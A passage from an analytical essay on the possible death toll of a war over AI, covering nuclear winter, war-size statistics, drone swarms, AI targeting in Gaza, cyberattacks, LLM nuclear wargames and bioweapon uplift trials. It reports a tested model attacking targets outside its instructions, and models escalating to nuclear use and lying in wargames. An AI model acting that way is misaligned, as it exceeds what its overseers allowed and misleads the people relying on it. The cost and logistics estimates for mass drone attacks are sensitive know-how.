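Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that scientists' employers influence their conclusions. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories benefit from a strategy that relies on the ability to strike first, and a nuclear winter would make striking first suicidal. This is a reason to check the laboratories' work carefully, but it does not show how high the smoke would rise. The Livermore result also partly supports the university scientists, and Reisner himself told the science magazine Eos that the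 question was unresolved. A United Nations panel is expected to report on it in 2027.

The food calculations are uncertain too. Xia and colleagues found that the world could feed everyone even after the larger war between India and Pakistan if people shared food equally across borders, wasted none of it and ate all the crops now fed to animals. Few people would expect all of that, but some trade would probably survive. The calculations left out emergency foods. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) estimates that the United States could feed its population on edible microbes and synthetic food, using about 16 per cent of its yearly natural gas production and factories costing about $530 billion. A country that had just lost its main cities could not build those factories, so these foods would mostly help countries outside the war. Xia and colleagues also left out shortages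 of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse.

The risk of famine also matters to a government considering a first strike. Carl Sagan, who helped introduce the idea of nuclear winter, argued in the 1980s that a large nuclear attack could ruin the attacker even without retaliation. Ross reports that later researchers call this "self-assured destruction". In the larger war between India and Pakistan, the United States would lose around 80 per cent of its food supply without being bombed. Destroying a few data centres would not require burning many cities, but a government that planned to disarm a nuclear rival would have to be very sure that the sceptics were right about the smoke.

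### De Garis's curve

De Garis bases his estimate of billions of deaths on the tolls of past wars, not on famine. He plots 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, and extends the line to the late twenty-first century. He gives no formula, but the simplest such curve is an exponential, in which the toll grows by the same percentage every year.

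There are 130 years between 1815 and 1945, and 145 between 1945 and 2090. If a major war killed *a* people in 1815 and *b* in 1945, and deaths keep growing at the same rate, a major war in 2090 would kill *b* × (*b*/*a*)^(145/130) people. If *a* is 1 million and *b* is 50 million, that is about 3.9 billion. If *b* is 100 million instead, it is 17 billion, far more than the roughly 10 billion people demographers expect to be alive then.

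His Napoleonic figure is also low. Many estimates fall between 3 and 6 million, because disease killed more soldiers than battle did and civilians died too. The table shows the result if 5 million died. Its last column does the same for deaths as a share of world population, assuming about 1 billion people in 1815 and, for the Second World War, Cirillo and Taleb's figure of 2.3 billion.

| Napoleonic deaths | Second World War deaths | Deaths in 2090 if the number keeps growing | Share of humanity killed in 2090 if the share keeps growing |
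|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50 million | 3.9 billion | 67% |
| 1 million | 100 million | 17 billion | 290% |
| 5 million | 50 million | 650 million | 11% |
| 5 million | 100 million | 2.8 billion | 48% |

Two of these eight results are impossible. The other six range from 650 million deaths to about 6.7 billion (67 per cent of 10 billion), entirely because historians are uncertain about two old wars.

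The choice of wars matters even more. The Taiping Rebellion in China, which ended in 1864, killed 20 to 30 million people, at least as many as de Garis gives for the First World War. A curve from 20 million in 1864 to 50 million in 1945 reaches only about 260 million in 2090. Over a longer period the trend may disappear. Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimate for the wars of China's Three Kingdoms, in the third century, is 38 million deaths, or 19 per cent of everyone then alive, compared with about 3 per cent for the Second World War. The ancient figures are very unreliable, since a census taken after a war may show fewer people partly because fewer officials are left to count them. Still, if they are even half right, a disaster involving armies with swords and spears killed a larger share of humanity than the Second World War, which was fought with machine guns, bombers and atomic bombs.

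De Garis also leaves out everything since 1945. On the lowest of his curves, a major war in 2000 would have killed about 260 million people, and no war since 1945 has killed a tenth of that. He could fairly reply that none of them was a major war in his sense, but that leaves him with only three data points.

His figures also don't measure the power of weapons. The Second World War killed more people than the First partly because it lasted longer, covered more of the world and included deliberate extermination. Better weapons contributed, but the curve doesn't separate their effect from the effects of these other causes.

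### Why the largest wars dominate the figures

Three wars would be too few to show a trend even if historians knew the tolls exactly, because wars differ so much in size. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The median war had 7,900 battle deaths, and the Second World War had 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many.

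Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Extreme cases are rare, but far less rare than they are for heights, and one can be larger than all the others combined. The average is then a poor guide, because it depends mostly on whether the period happened to include a giant war.

Clauset and colleagues report that, among wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, a tenfold increase in size makes a war about 3.4 times rarer. At that rate, roughly one such war in 60 would be as large as the Second World War. About 50 of the 95 wars were above the threshold, so we would expect about one war that large by chance, even if wars were not getting deadlier.

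On the same curve, a war above the threshold has about a 1 in 540 chance of reaching a billion battle deaths. If such wars kept starting as often as they did between 1823 and 2003, there would be about 18 more by 2090, and the chance that one of them reached a billion battle deaths would be about 3 per cent. This is not a forecast, because the curve must stop working somewhere beyond the size of the Second World War, and the records cannot show where. A billion is 60 times the toll of the largest war on record, and the data cover only battle deaths, although no country or alliance has anything like a billion soldiers.

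### Whether war has declined

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence of nearly every kind, including war, has declined over the long run. He compared historians' estimates of the deaths in past wars and atrocities with the world's population at the time. By this measure, several ancient and medieval disasters were worse than the world wars. He also pointed out that the great powers have not fought each other since the Korean War. He attributed the decline to stronger governments, trade and changing moral attitudes, among other causes, but did not claim that another huge war was impossible.

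Cirillo and Taleb object that dividing war deaths by population makes old wars look larger. They quote the psychologist Robert Epstein, who wrote that by this logic Pinker would be satisfied with two million war deaths in 2050 if the world had nine billion people by then. The share of people killed is the better measure of a person's risk of dying in a war, but the number killed better measures how much harm wars do.

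Their own study covers 565 conflicts since AD 1 that killed more than 3,000 people each, including some mass killings by dictators. They used low, middle and high estimates of deaths, both raw and adjusted for population. The tail was so heavy that the ordinary formulas gave an infinite average, so they capped deaths at the world's population. For conflicts that would have killed at least 145,000 people at today's population, the recorded average was 17.7 million, but they estimated the true average at about 36.9 million. The recorded average is too low because history probably does not yet include the rarest and worst events. When they randomly removed up to a tenth of the large conflicts, the tail almost always stayed as heavy.

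They also found that conflicts that killed at least 5 million people started 93 years apart on average, at very irregular intervals. In 2015 they concluded that about sixty years without one was far too short to show a decline. If such conflicts start at random with an average gap of 93 years, about half of the gaps last sixty years or more (e^(−60/93) is 0.52).

This finding is weaker than it appears. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb writes that the risk of violent conflict has not been decreasing, but in 2015 he and Cirillo said the data were neither for nor against a change. The 2015 statement is safer, because if it takes centuries of records to detect a change in the frequency of giant wars, the same records cannot show that nuclear deterrence, or anything else since 1945, has made no difference.

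Aaron Clauset reached a similar result in 2018 from the 95 wars between states. He modelled wars as starting at a steady rate, with sizes drawn from one unchanging distribution, and found that this could produce both the violent early twentieth century and the calmer decades after 1945. By his estimate, the calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant evidence of a trend. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller separated how often states start conflicts from how deadly those conflicts become. He found that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow very large.

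Clauset and his co-authors have since studied how wars grow. They took yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and measured escalation by dividing each year's figure by the one before. A war's length explained little of its death toll, since some wars lasted decades and killed few people. In civil wars, fighting was about as likely to become ten or even a hundred times deadlier in a year as to become less deadly by the same factor. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states did not. When the researchers removed escalation from their model, it produced too few large wars.

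The data include only 22 interstate wars with yearly figures, so the contrast with civil wars is tentative. If it holds, it counts a little against de Garis's war between factions and makes a war between America and China more worrying. A war's size in its first year is a poor guide to its final size, so a government that bombed a few data centres expecting a small war could end up in a much larger one.

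### Weapons that have no record

These data are useful for judging how often governments go to war and how easily a war can grow. They contain almost no information about what a new weapon could do, because armies fought nearly all the wars in them with conventional weapons. In 1940, a statistician with perfect records of every war since 1815 could not have used them to predict that a single bomb would destroy a city five years later.

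We also cannot predict how many people a weapon will kill from its power alone, because governments may not use it. Germany had nerve gas in the Second World War but did not use it in battle, partly because it feared retaliation. The nuclear powers have had thousands of warheads since the 1950s but have exploded none of them in war.

Suppose a new weapon made wars ten times deadlier, and governments were so afraid of it that they started only a twentieth as many. The expected number of deaths would fall by half, although the worst possible war would be ten times worse. Researchers can't learn in advance from records of past wars how much deadlier a new weapon will make wars or how many it will deter. To estimate the worst case, they have to study the weapon itself, as the soot modellers do for nuclear war. For drone swarms or an engineered pathogen, they would have to work out how many people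 one attack could reach and what could stop it.

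## Autonomous and cyber weapons

AI does not make an explosive more powerful. It could still raise the death toll of weapons that people aim, in four ways:

- One person could control hundreds of weapons instead of one.
- Software could find targets that human analysts would miss or take weeks to find.
- Machines could attack so quickly that leaders had little time to stop a fight from growing.
- Killing could become cheap enough for more governments and groups to do it on a large scale.

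The same software can also save lives. An army that knows exactly which flat an enemy officer is in may kill him with one small bomb instead of flattening his street. But the army may also use the software to list many more officers, and bomb a hundred streets a day to kill them.

### Drones as weapons of mass destruction

*Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, defines lethal autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can attack people and objects without further human help. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worries less about robot tanks than about small flying weapons. He told Breaking Defense that there are far cheaper ways to kill a city's inhabitants than $9 million tanks, and that full autonomy "creates cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

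The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) calls a weapon scalable if its owner can do more damage just by having more of it. Rifles are not scalable because each one needs a soldier, who must be trained, fed and persuaded to shoot. If weapons find their own victims, a handful of people could launch as many as they could buy. Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film about palm-sized killer drones, and said in an interview with Crowder (2017) that he wanted viewers to understand this.

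Zachary Kallenborn, an American weapons analyst, wants governments to class swarms of armed drones as weapons of mass destruction if the drones move by themselves, choose their own targets and work together. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that such a swarm could exceed any threshold for mass casualties. His START talk, *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, compares swarms with chemical weapons and perhaps small nuclear ones, and adds that swarms could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers.

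The label would bring swarms under existing treaties, and a government might cite the use of a swarm to justify military intervention. But Kallenborn expects swarms to be a poor strategic deterrent, so he does not think they could do everything nuclear weapons do.

### What 100,000 deaths would cost

Suppose a drone costs $500, one in five succeeds, and each success kills one person. Killing 100,000 people would then take 500,000 drones and cost $250 million. In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke report a lower estimate of $40 million from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. He assumes $100 drones that succeed half the time, and doubles the cost to pay for delivery.

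A nuclear bomb dropped on a large city could kill as many people for less money. Maas and his co-authors cite estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead and $4.9 million for an American B61 bomb. These estimates exclude the cost of reactors, enrichment plants and years of sanctions. Someone with $250 million but no uranium cannot buy a warhead, so cheap drones matter most to those without nuclear weapons.

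The war in Ukraine offers a check on these assumptions. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, or about 500,000 every six weeks. A pilot steers these drones through an onboard camera. The ministry expected to pay about $2.6 billion, or just under $600 each. RUSI researchers reported early that year that 60 to 80 per cent of such drones failed to reach their targets. Roman Kostenko, a senior member of Ukraine's parliament, told the *New York Times* in March 2025 that drones caused about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides.

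A drone can reach its target without killing anyone. Ukraine claimed that more than 400,000 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded in 2025. If drones caused 70 per cent of those casualties and Ukraine used 4.5 million drones, that is about 16 drones per casualty. If a quarter of the casualties died, it is about 64 per death. These estimates are very rough, because the casualty figure comes from one side and many of the drones were attacking vehicles. Soldiers hide in trenches and carry jammers, so people in an unprepared city would be easier to kill, at least for the first hour.

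Little of the killing in Ukraine has been autonomous. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that pilots control most of the drones remotely and that the drones do not work together. Some drones can steer themselves over the last stretch after a pilot has picked the target, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that this could raise the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. AI-equipped drones made up well under 1 per cent of Ukraine's drone purchases in 2024. Some models used there could in principle choose their own targets, but Maas and colleagues found it hard to establish whether anyone had used them that way.

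The table shows how much the assumptions matter. It leaves out the cost of delivery.

| Price and success rate | Drones needed for 100,000 deaths | Cost of the drones |
|---|---|---|
| $100, half succeed (Aguirre) | 200,000 | $20 million |
| $500, 75 per cent succeed | 133,000 | $67 million |
| $500, 20 per cent succeed | 500,000 | $250 million |
| $500, one death for every 64 drones | 6.4 million | $3.2 billion |

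### Getting the drones to their victims

Maas and colleagues doubt that drone swarms will soon be able to kill a million people, their threshold for a global catastrophe. They rely partly on a 2019 estimate that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. That estimate is badly outdated, since Ukraine alone now buys that many in a few hours.

Their doubts about delivery have held up better. Most first-person-view drones can fly only 10 or 20 kilometres, so an attacker has to bring them close. Ukraine spent about 18 months preparing its June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, which used 117 drones smuggled into Russia. If a boxed drone takes up 25 litres, 500,000 would fill about 190 large shipping containers. The attacker would have to park them around the city and open them at about the same time without the police noticing.

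Much smaller weapons would remove this obstacle. According to a World Economic Forum article (2022), special low-power chips could shrink autonomous weapons to a few centimetres across, and a million of them would fit in one container. At the time, a fully autonomous drone had to be about 50 centimetres across to carry its processor and battery. Maas and colleagues doubt that very small drones could carry enough power and explosive to do much more than spy.

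Pilots are the other bottleneck, and autonomy would remove it. If a pilot can fly 20 missions a day, 1,000 pilots would need 25 days to fly 500,000 missions. By the second day, people would stay indoors and the army would hunt the pilots. Autonomous drones could all attack in the first hour. They would still need to coordinate, or dozens might chase the same person. Scharre points out that armies have squads, companies and battalions because no commander can give orders to 10,000 soldiers individually. He thinks software could coordinate that many drones directly, but he expects such swarms to take decades to transform warfare.

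Choussat (2026) argues that few barriers remain, because drones can already fly through buildings, follow people and carry simple explosives. Killing civilians indiscriminately also takes less skill than hitting a well-protected target on a battlefield. He is probably right that the technology is nearly ready. But being able to kill one civilian with a drone doesn't mean an attacker could kill 100,000, and closed doors, nets and interceptor drones would all reduce the toll. Large states at war are best able to overcome these problems, but they already have missiles and bombers.

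### How armies use AI to choose targets

The most detailed account of AI target selection comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that early in the war, people often approved a target in about 20 seconds, mainly checking that it was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. They also said the army allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians.

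The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence from different sources, and said analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

If the officers were right, the rule about bystanders was far more dangerous than the software's mistakes. For every 100 people on the list, the system would have marked about 10 wrongly, while the rule would have allowed the army to kill at least 1,500 civilians in attacking all 100. The software produced the long list, but commanders decided how many bystanders could be killed for each person on it. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said that another system had produced 100 targets a day in 2021, whereas analysts had previously found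 about 50 a year in Gaza.

The 2026 war with Iran involved even more targets. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, or about 360 a day, and that Israel hit thousands more. Both countries used AI to track their own forces and possible targets and to assign strikes. Iran used it to track tankers and American helicopters. The Pentagon usually answers fears about such systems by citing a policy that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the policy is about autonomous weapons, and it sets no minimum time for an officer to check a target that software suggests.

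Neither war shows how many people would have lived if the armies had chosen targets without AI. Air forces in the 1940s chose targets with maps and photographs, and they destroyed whole cities. AI probably makes more difference to an army that insists on a specific target for every bomb, because such an army can run out of targets while it still has bombs.

### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks kill people indirectly, for example by preventing a hospital from treating them, and investigators have confirmed very few such deaths. In 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital trust later found that a long wait for a result had contributed to a patient's death. In 2020 a cyberattack forced an ambulance in Düsseldorf to take a dying woman to a more distant hospital, but prosecutors could not show that the delay killed her.

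Such cases probably understate the harm, because death certificates do not list ransomware as a cause of death. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay compared deaths in American hospitals before and during attacks. They estimated that ransomware killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, between 2016 and 2021.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that recent models had outpaced the earlier trend on its hacking tasks. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* describes later results from the institute. With its cyber safeguards switched off, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its instructions in 29 per cent of simulated runs, by tampering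 with software the targets relied on. An older OpenAI model did this in 6 per cent of runs.

Breaking into a network still falls far short of killing thousands of people. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainian customers. Engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by driving to the substations and closing switches by hand.

A long power cut would be much worse. When an accidental blackout hit New York City for about a day in August 2003, about 90 more people died than usual, according to the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell. If a blackout of the whole United States killed people at the same rate for a month, about 115,000 would die. The death toll would probably be higher, because water pumps would stop and hospitals would run out of fuel for their generators. But the attackers would have to keep the power off while thousands of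 engineers tried to restore it, and no hackers have kept the power off on such a scale for even a day. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their systems before attackers do.

### Speed, and machines that play leaders in a nuclear crisis

Faster decisions could lead to deaths from weapons that already exist. Scharre compares the danger to a "flash crash", in which trading programs react to each other and share prices collapse within minutes. Stock exchanges can halt trading when this happens, but nobody can halt a war in the same way. He fears a "flash war", in which fighting between armed machines escalates before their owners understand what is happening.

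AI Frontiers argues that AI will not make nuclear decisions. Leaders rarely doubt their own judgement enough to give up the most important decision of their lives, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of it. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese army requests for AI projects found none about nuclear decisions. But leaders may have less time to think, because new missiles that use AI-enabled navigation to manoeuvre around radar could cut the warning of an attack from 15–30 minutes to less than 10. A president with so little time might rely heavily on advice that officials had prepared with AI.

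Researchers have therefore tested what language models recommend in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie about them.

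In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached tactical nuclear use or went beyond it. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Time pressure changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its open-ended games, but in all of its games with a deadline.

The rules made these results more likely. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Nuclear moves also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an "accident", which always made the move more extreme. Two of the three all-out wars happened because an accident turned a lesser move by GPT-5.2 into a full nuclear attack. One of those moves was only a final warning, but the other was already a campaign of nuclear strikes. The 95 per cent also includes threats of all-out attack,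 because Payne placed them above tactical use on his scale. He accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

Models gave less escalatory answers in a much larger test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 9,514 multiple-choice questions to eight American and Chinese models, five times each. On questions about escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time and to threaten their use 8 to 22 per cent of the time.

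The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Payne counts games while Jensen and colleagues count individual answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each, counting both players. If each decision independently had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of 31-decision games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). Deadlines and the reward for escalation could plausibly explain much of the remaining difference.

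Inconsistent advice may be a bigger problem than aggressive advice. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent of the questions, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States, though real differences in strategy might justify some of that gap.

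Even the language a model reasons in can affect its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one country has nuclear weapons and can win by launching them. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. A model whose advice depends on such details could mislead a leader who asks only once.

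Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Payne cites an earlier study in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. In another early wargame, reported by Stanford HAI, all five models escalated, and the most aggressive was the only one not trained on human feedback. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear wargames, caution that such games are evidence about language models, not human leaders. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they suggest that the models learned from strategists who wrote a great deal about threats and resolve and much less about how to accept defeat.

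### Compared with nuclear arsenals

Drones could not replace nuclear weapons for killing on the largest scale. In the earlier projection of a war between America and Russia, explosions and fires kill 360 million people before any famine. If each death took five drones, an attacker would need 1.8 billion drones to kill as many people, about 400 times what Ukraine planned to buy in 2025. They would cost $900 billion, about a third of what the world spends on its armed forces each year. The attacker would also have to deliver them across whole continents while people defended themselves. Cyberattacks might kill large numbers if they kept essential services off for months, but nobody has shown how to do that.

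These weapons would change mass killing mainly by making it easier and more selective. A government with phone records, face recognition and enough autonomous drones might be able to kill a city's AI researchers and spare their neighbours, which a nuclear bomb cannot do. It would also need far fewer soldiers willing to shoot, which would help de Garis's Terrans because they could not count on the army.

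Katzke and Futerman fear a limited attack on a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme, and cheap, precise weapons would also give a government more ways to make one.

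## Biological weapons and other weapons that copy themselves

Killing a billion people with drones or ordinary bombs would take a vast number of them, because each can explode only once. A contagious disease can start with a handful of people and spread to every continent. If a new weapon could make a war over AI deadlier than the world wars without a huge arsenal, it would probably be one that copies itself.

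### Joy's comparison

Joy's warning in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) centred on self-copying. He argued that nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that even chemical and biological weapons tended to need large programmes. He feared genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines out of individual molecules). He expected that companies would develop these technologies for profit and the knowledge would spread. Small groups, or even one person, could then cause mass destruction without large facilities or rare materials.

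Joy had in mind people like Theodore Kaczynski, the former mathematician known as the Unabomber, who killed three people with home-made bombs over 17 years. Joy thought we were lucky that Kaczynski had not been a molecular biologist.

Joy counts biological weapons among those of the twentieth century, and germs have always copied themselves, so copying does not fully separate the two centuries' weapons. His new claim about biology concerns who could make such a weapon. For robots and nanomachines, the copying would also be new, since nobody has built a machine that can make another one from raw materials.

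### Why copying matters

The damage from bombs depends on how many the attacker has, while the damage from a contagious disease depends mainly on *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects. If *R* is 2, one case leads to 2 more, then 4, then 8, and the twentieth round has about a million new cases. An outbreak that started with 1,000 cases would reach that number only about ten rounds sooner.

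The growth stops when too few people are left to infect. In the simplest model, everyone mixes evenly, nobody changes their behaviour and people who recover are immune. The share of people who eventually catch the disease, *z*, then satisfies *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*). The table applies this equation to a city of a million people.

| Average number each person infects (*R*) | Total cases if the outbreak starts with 10 | Total cases if it starts with 1,000 |
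|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1.2 | 314,000 | 318,000 |
| 2 | 797,000 | 797,000 |

When *R* is below 1, a hundred times as many first cases cause about a hundred times the harm, much as a hundred times as many bombs would. When *R* is above 1, the number of first cases hardly affects the total harm, as long as the outbreak does not die out by chance at the start.

Real epidemics usually do less damage than this model predicts. People stay at home when their neighbours fall ill, governments close schools, and doctors isolate patients and eventually vaccinate everyone else. If *R* starts at 2 and these measures prevent half the infections, *R* falls to 1 and the outbreak stops growing. But epidemics can still kill many people. The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million, which would be about 230 million at today's population, and the Black Death killed between a third and half of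 Europe's population.

### Whether knowledge is enough

The main objection to Joy is that making a biological weapon takes skills that nobody can learn by reading, such as recognising by eye that an experiment is going wrong. Scientists call this tacit knowledge. The Soviet programme had government backing and employed tens of thousands of people, but Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former weapons scientists for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), found that Soviet teams struggled to reproduce work that colleagues had already done at another site.

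Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese sect with trained scientists among its members, tried to attack people with biological weapons several times in the early 1990s. As far as anyone knows, these attacks killed nobody. The sect did kill people with nerve gas, which does not copy itself. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people.

Joy's supporters can reply that these cases are old and that laboratory work keeps getting easier. Machines and commercial services now do jobs that once took a specialist years to learn. And unlike an army, a terrorist may not care whether a weapon can be stored or acts predictably. These are good reasons to expect the barrier to fall, though they don't show how much of it remains.

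A second objection is that defences will improve too. Joy rejects defensive "shields" because he thinks they would be at least as dangerous as the weapons. He has a point about nanotechnology, where the proposed defence was a second swarm of tiny machines, which might attack living things by mistake. But vaccines and better ventilation systems don't pose that danger. Companies produced the first covid-19 vaccines in less than a year, although well over a million people had died by then. Some defensive research is risky, because laboratories have to handle the germs they study. The last person known to have died of smallpox caught it in a British medical school in 1978.

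The astronomer Martin Rees, who shares many of Joy's fears, bet Steven Pinker that bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020. The outcome of the bet depends on whether covid-19 came from a laboratory, which investigators have not settled.

Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research, and he called America's decision to abandon biological weapons, which Richard Nixon announced in 1969, a "shining example". But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which suggests that Joy was too hopeful about voluntary restraint. The Soviet programme also weakens his claim that individuals are the new danger, because it means the largest known effort to turn contagious diseases into weapons was run by a superpower.

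### What AI adds

AI might replace some of the expert help that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of this in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work, without human guidance, on tasks resembling the steps of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the AI companies' safety filters off.

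Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn laboratory skills by watching others.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. So few people succeeded that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also got further through most of the work. When the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

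The trial was easier in some ways than a real attempt, since participants had an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies founded, helped fund the trial, though the paper says that funders had no authority over the trial's design.

The models tested are now well over a year old, and AI companies released several new ones during the trial. METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI systems, published a commentary by one of the people who ran the trial. He reports that the result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk. He also warns that the trial covers only one danger, a novice working alone, and may understate what people could do once they learned to use AI well. About 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture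 of their work. He wants a new trial roughly every six months, but nobody has yet published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

AI helps much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and on some tasks better than experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports about a fourfold gain in accuracy over the internet group. According to the review, people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers.

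That matters for a war, since a government or a well-funded faction would not rely on beginners in the laboratory. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. In July 2026 Anthropic said that it was treating its model Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. This means the company applies the CB-1 safeguards without claiming to have shown that anyone could make a weapon with the model's help. Anthropic later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same safeguards.

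The line between the two thresholds has become harder to draw. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's similar conclusion about the later Mythos 5.1, points out that this conclusion depends heavily on evaluations that take a great deal of human work. Such evaluations are hard to repeat for every new model, and an outside reviewer has to rely on what the company publishes.

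The newest test with human participants adds little. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a trial of whether a new model, Beam, helped novices plan a biological attack more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. The trial involved no laboratory work, covered only one disease and was too small to give a statistically significant result. It also compared one AI model with another, so even a clear result would not have shown how much AI helps compared with having none.

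On this evidence, AI has probably made it easier to plan a biological weapon and may have made it somewhat easier to build one. Nobody has published a laboratory trial with experienced biologists, who could make the most of AI's help.

### Nanotechnology

De Garis's secret colony of Cosmists develops a weapon that may use molecular machines. The idea comes largely from the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed "assemblers" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. An assembler would hold molecules in exact positions so that they reacted as its designer intended, and could build almost anything, including another assembler. Drexler warned that tough artificial bacteria could outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust in days. People came to call this scenario "grey goo".

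The chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought assemblers were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents his exchange of letters with Drexler. Smalley argued that a machine could not control a reaction with tiny fingers, because the fingers would be too fat to fit and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, which are molecular machines in living cells, already do precise chemistry without them.

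Smalley replied that enzymes need water, and that nothing working in water can make steel or a silicon crystal. If Drexler wanted to do without water, Smalley said, he had to explain what chemistry he would use instead. Drexler described a tiny factory with conveyors and positioning arms, which would hold molecules in place to prevent unwanted reactions. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that this method could make very few things.

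Later experiments count against Smalley's broadest doubts, but Drexler's goal is still a long way off. Researchers have used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can work on single atoms and molecules, to add carbon atoms in pairs at chosen spots on a silicon surface and link them into short chains. A machine that could copy itself would need to do this with many materials, at enormous speed, and without laboratory equipment around it. Joy thought in 2000 that the crucial breakthrough was quite likely within twenty years, but it has not happened.

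By 2003 Drexler was describing factories with no roaming, self-copying machines, so anyone who wanted grey goo would have to design it on purpose. A superintelligence might manage that, but de Garis's Terrans must launch their planned attack before one exists.

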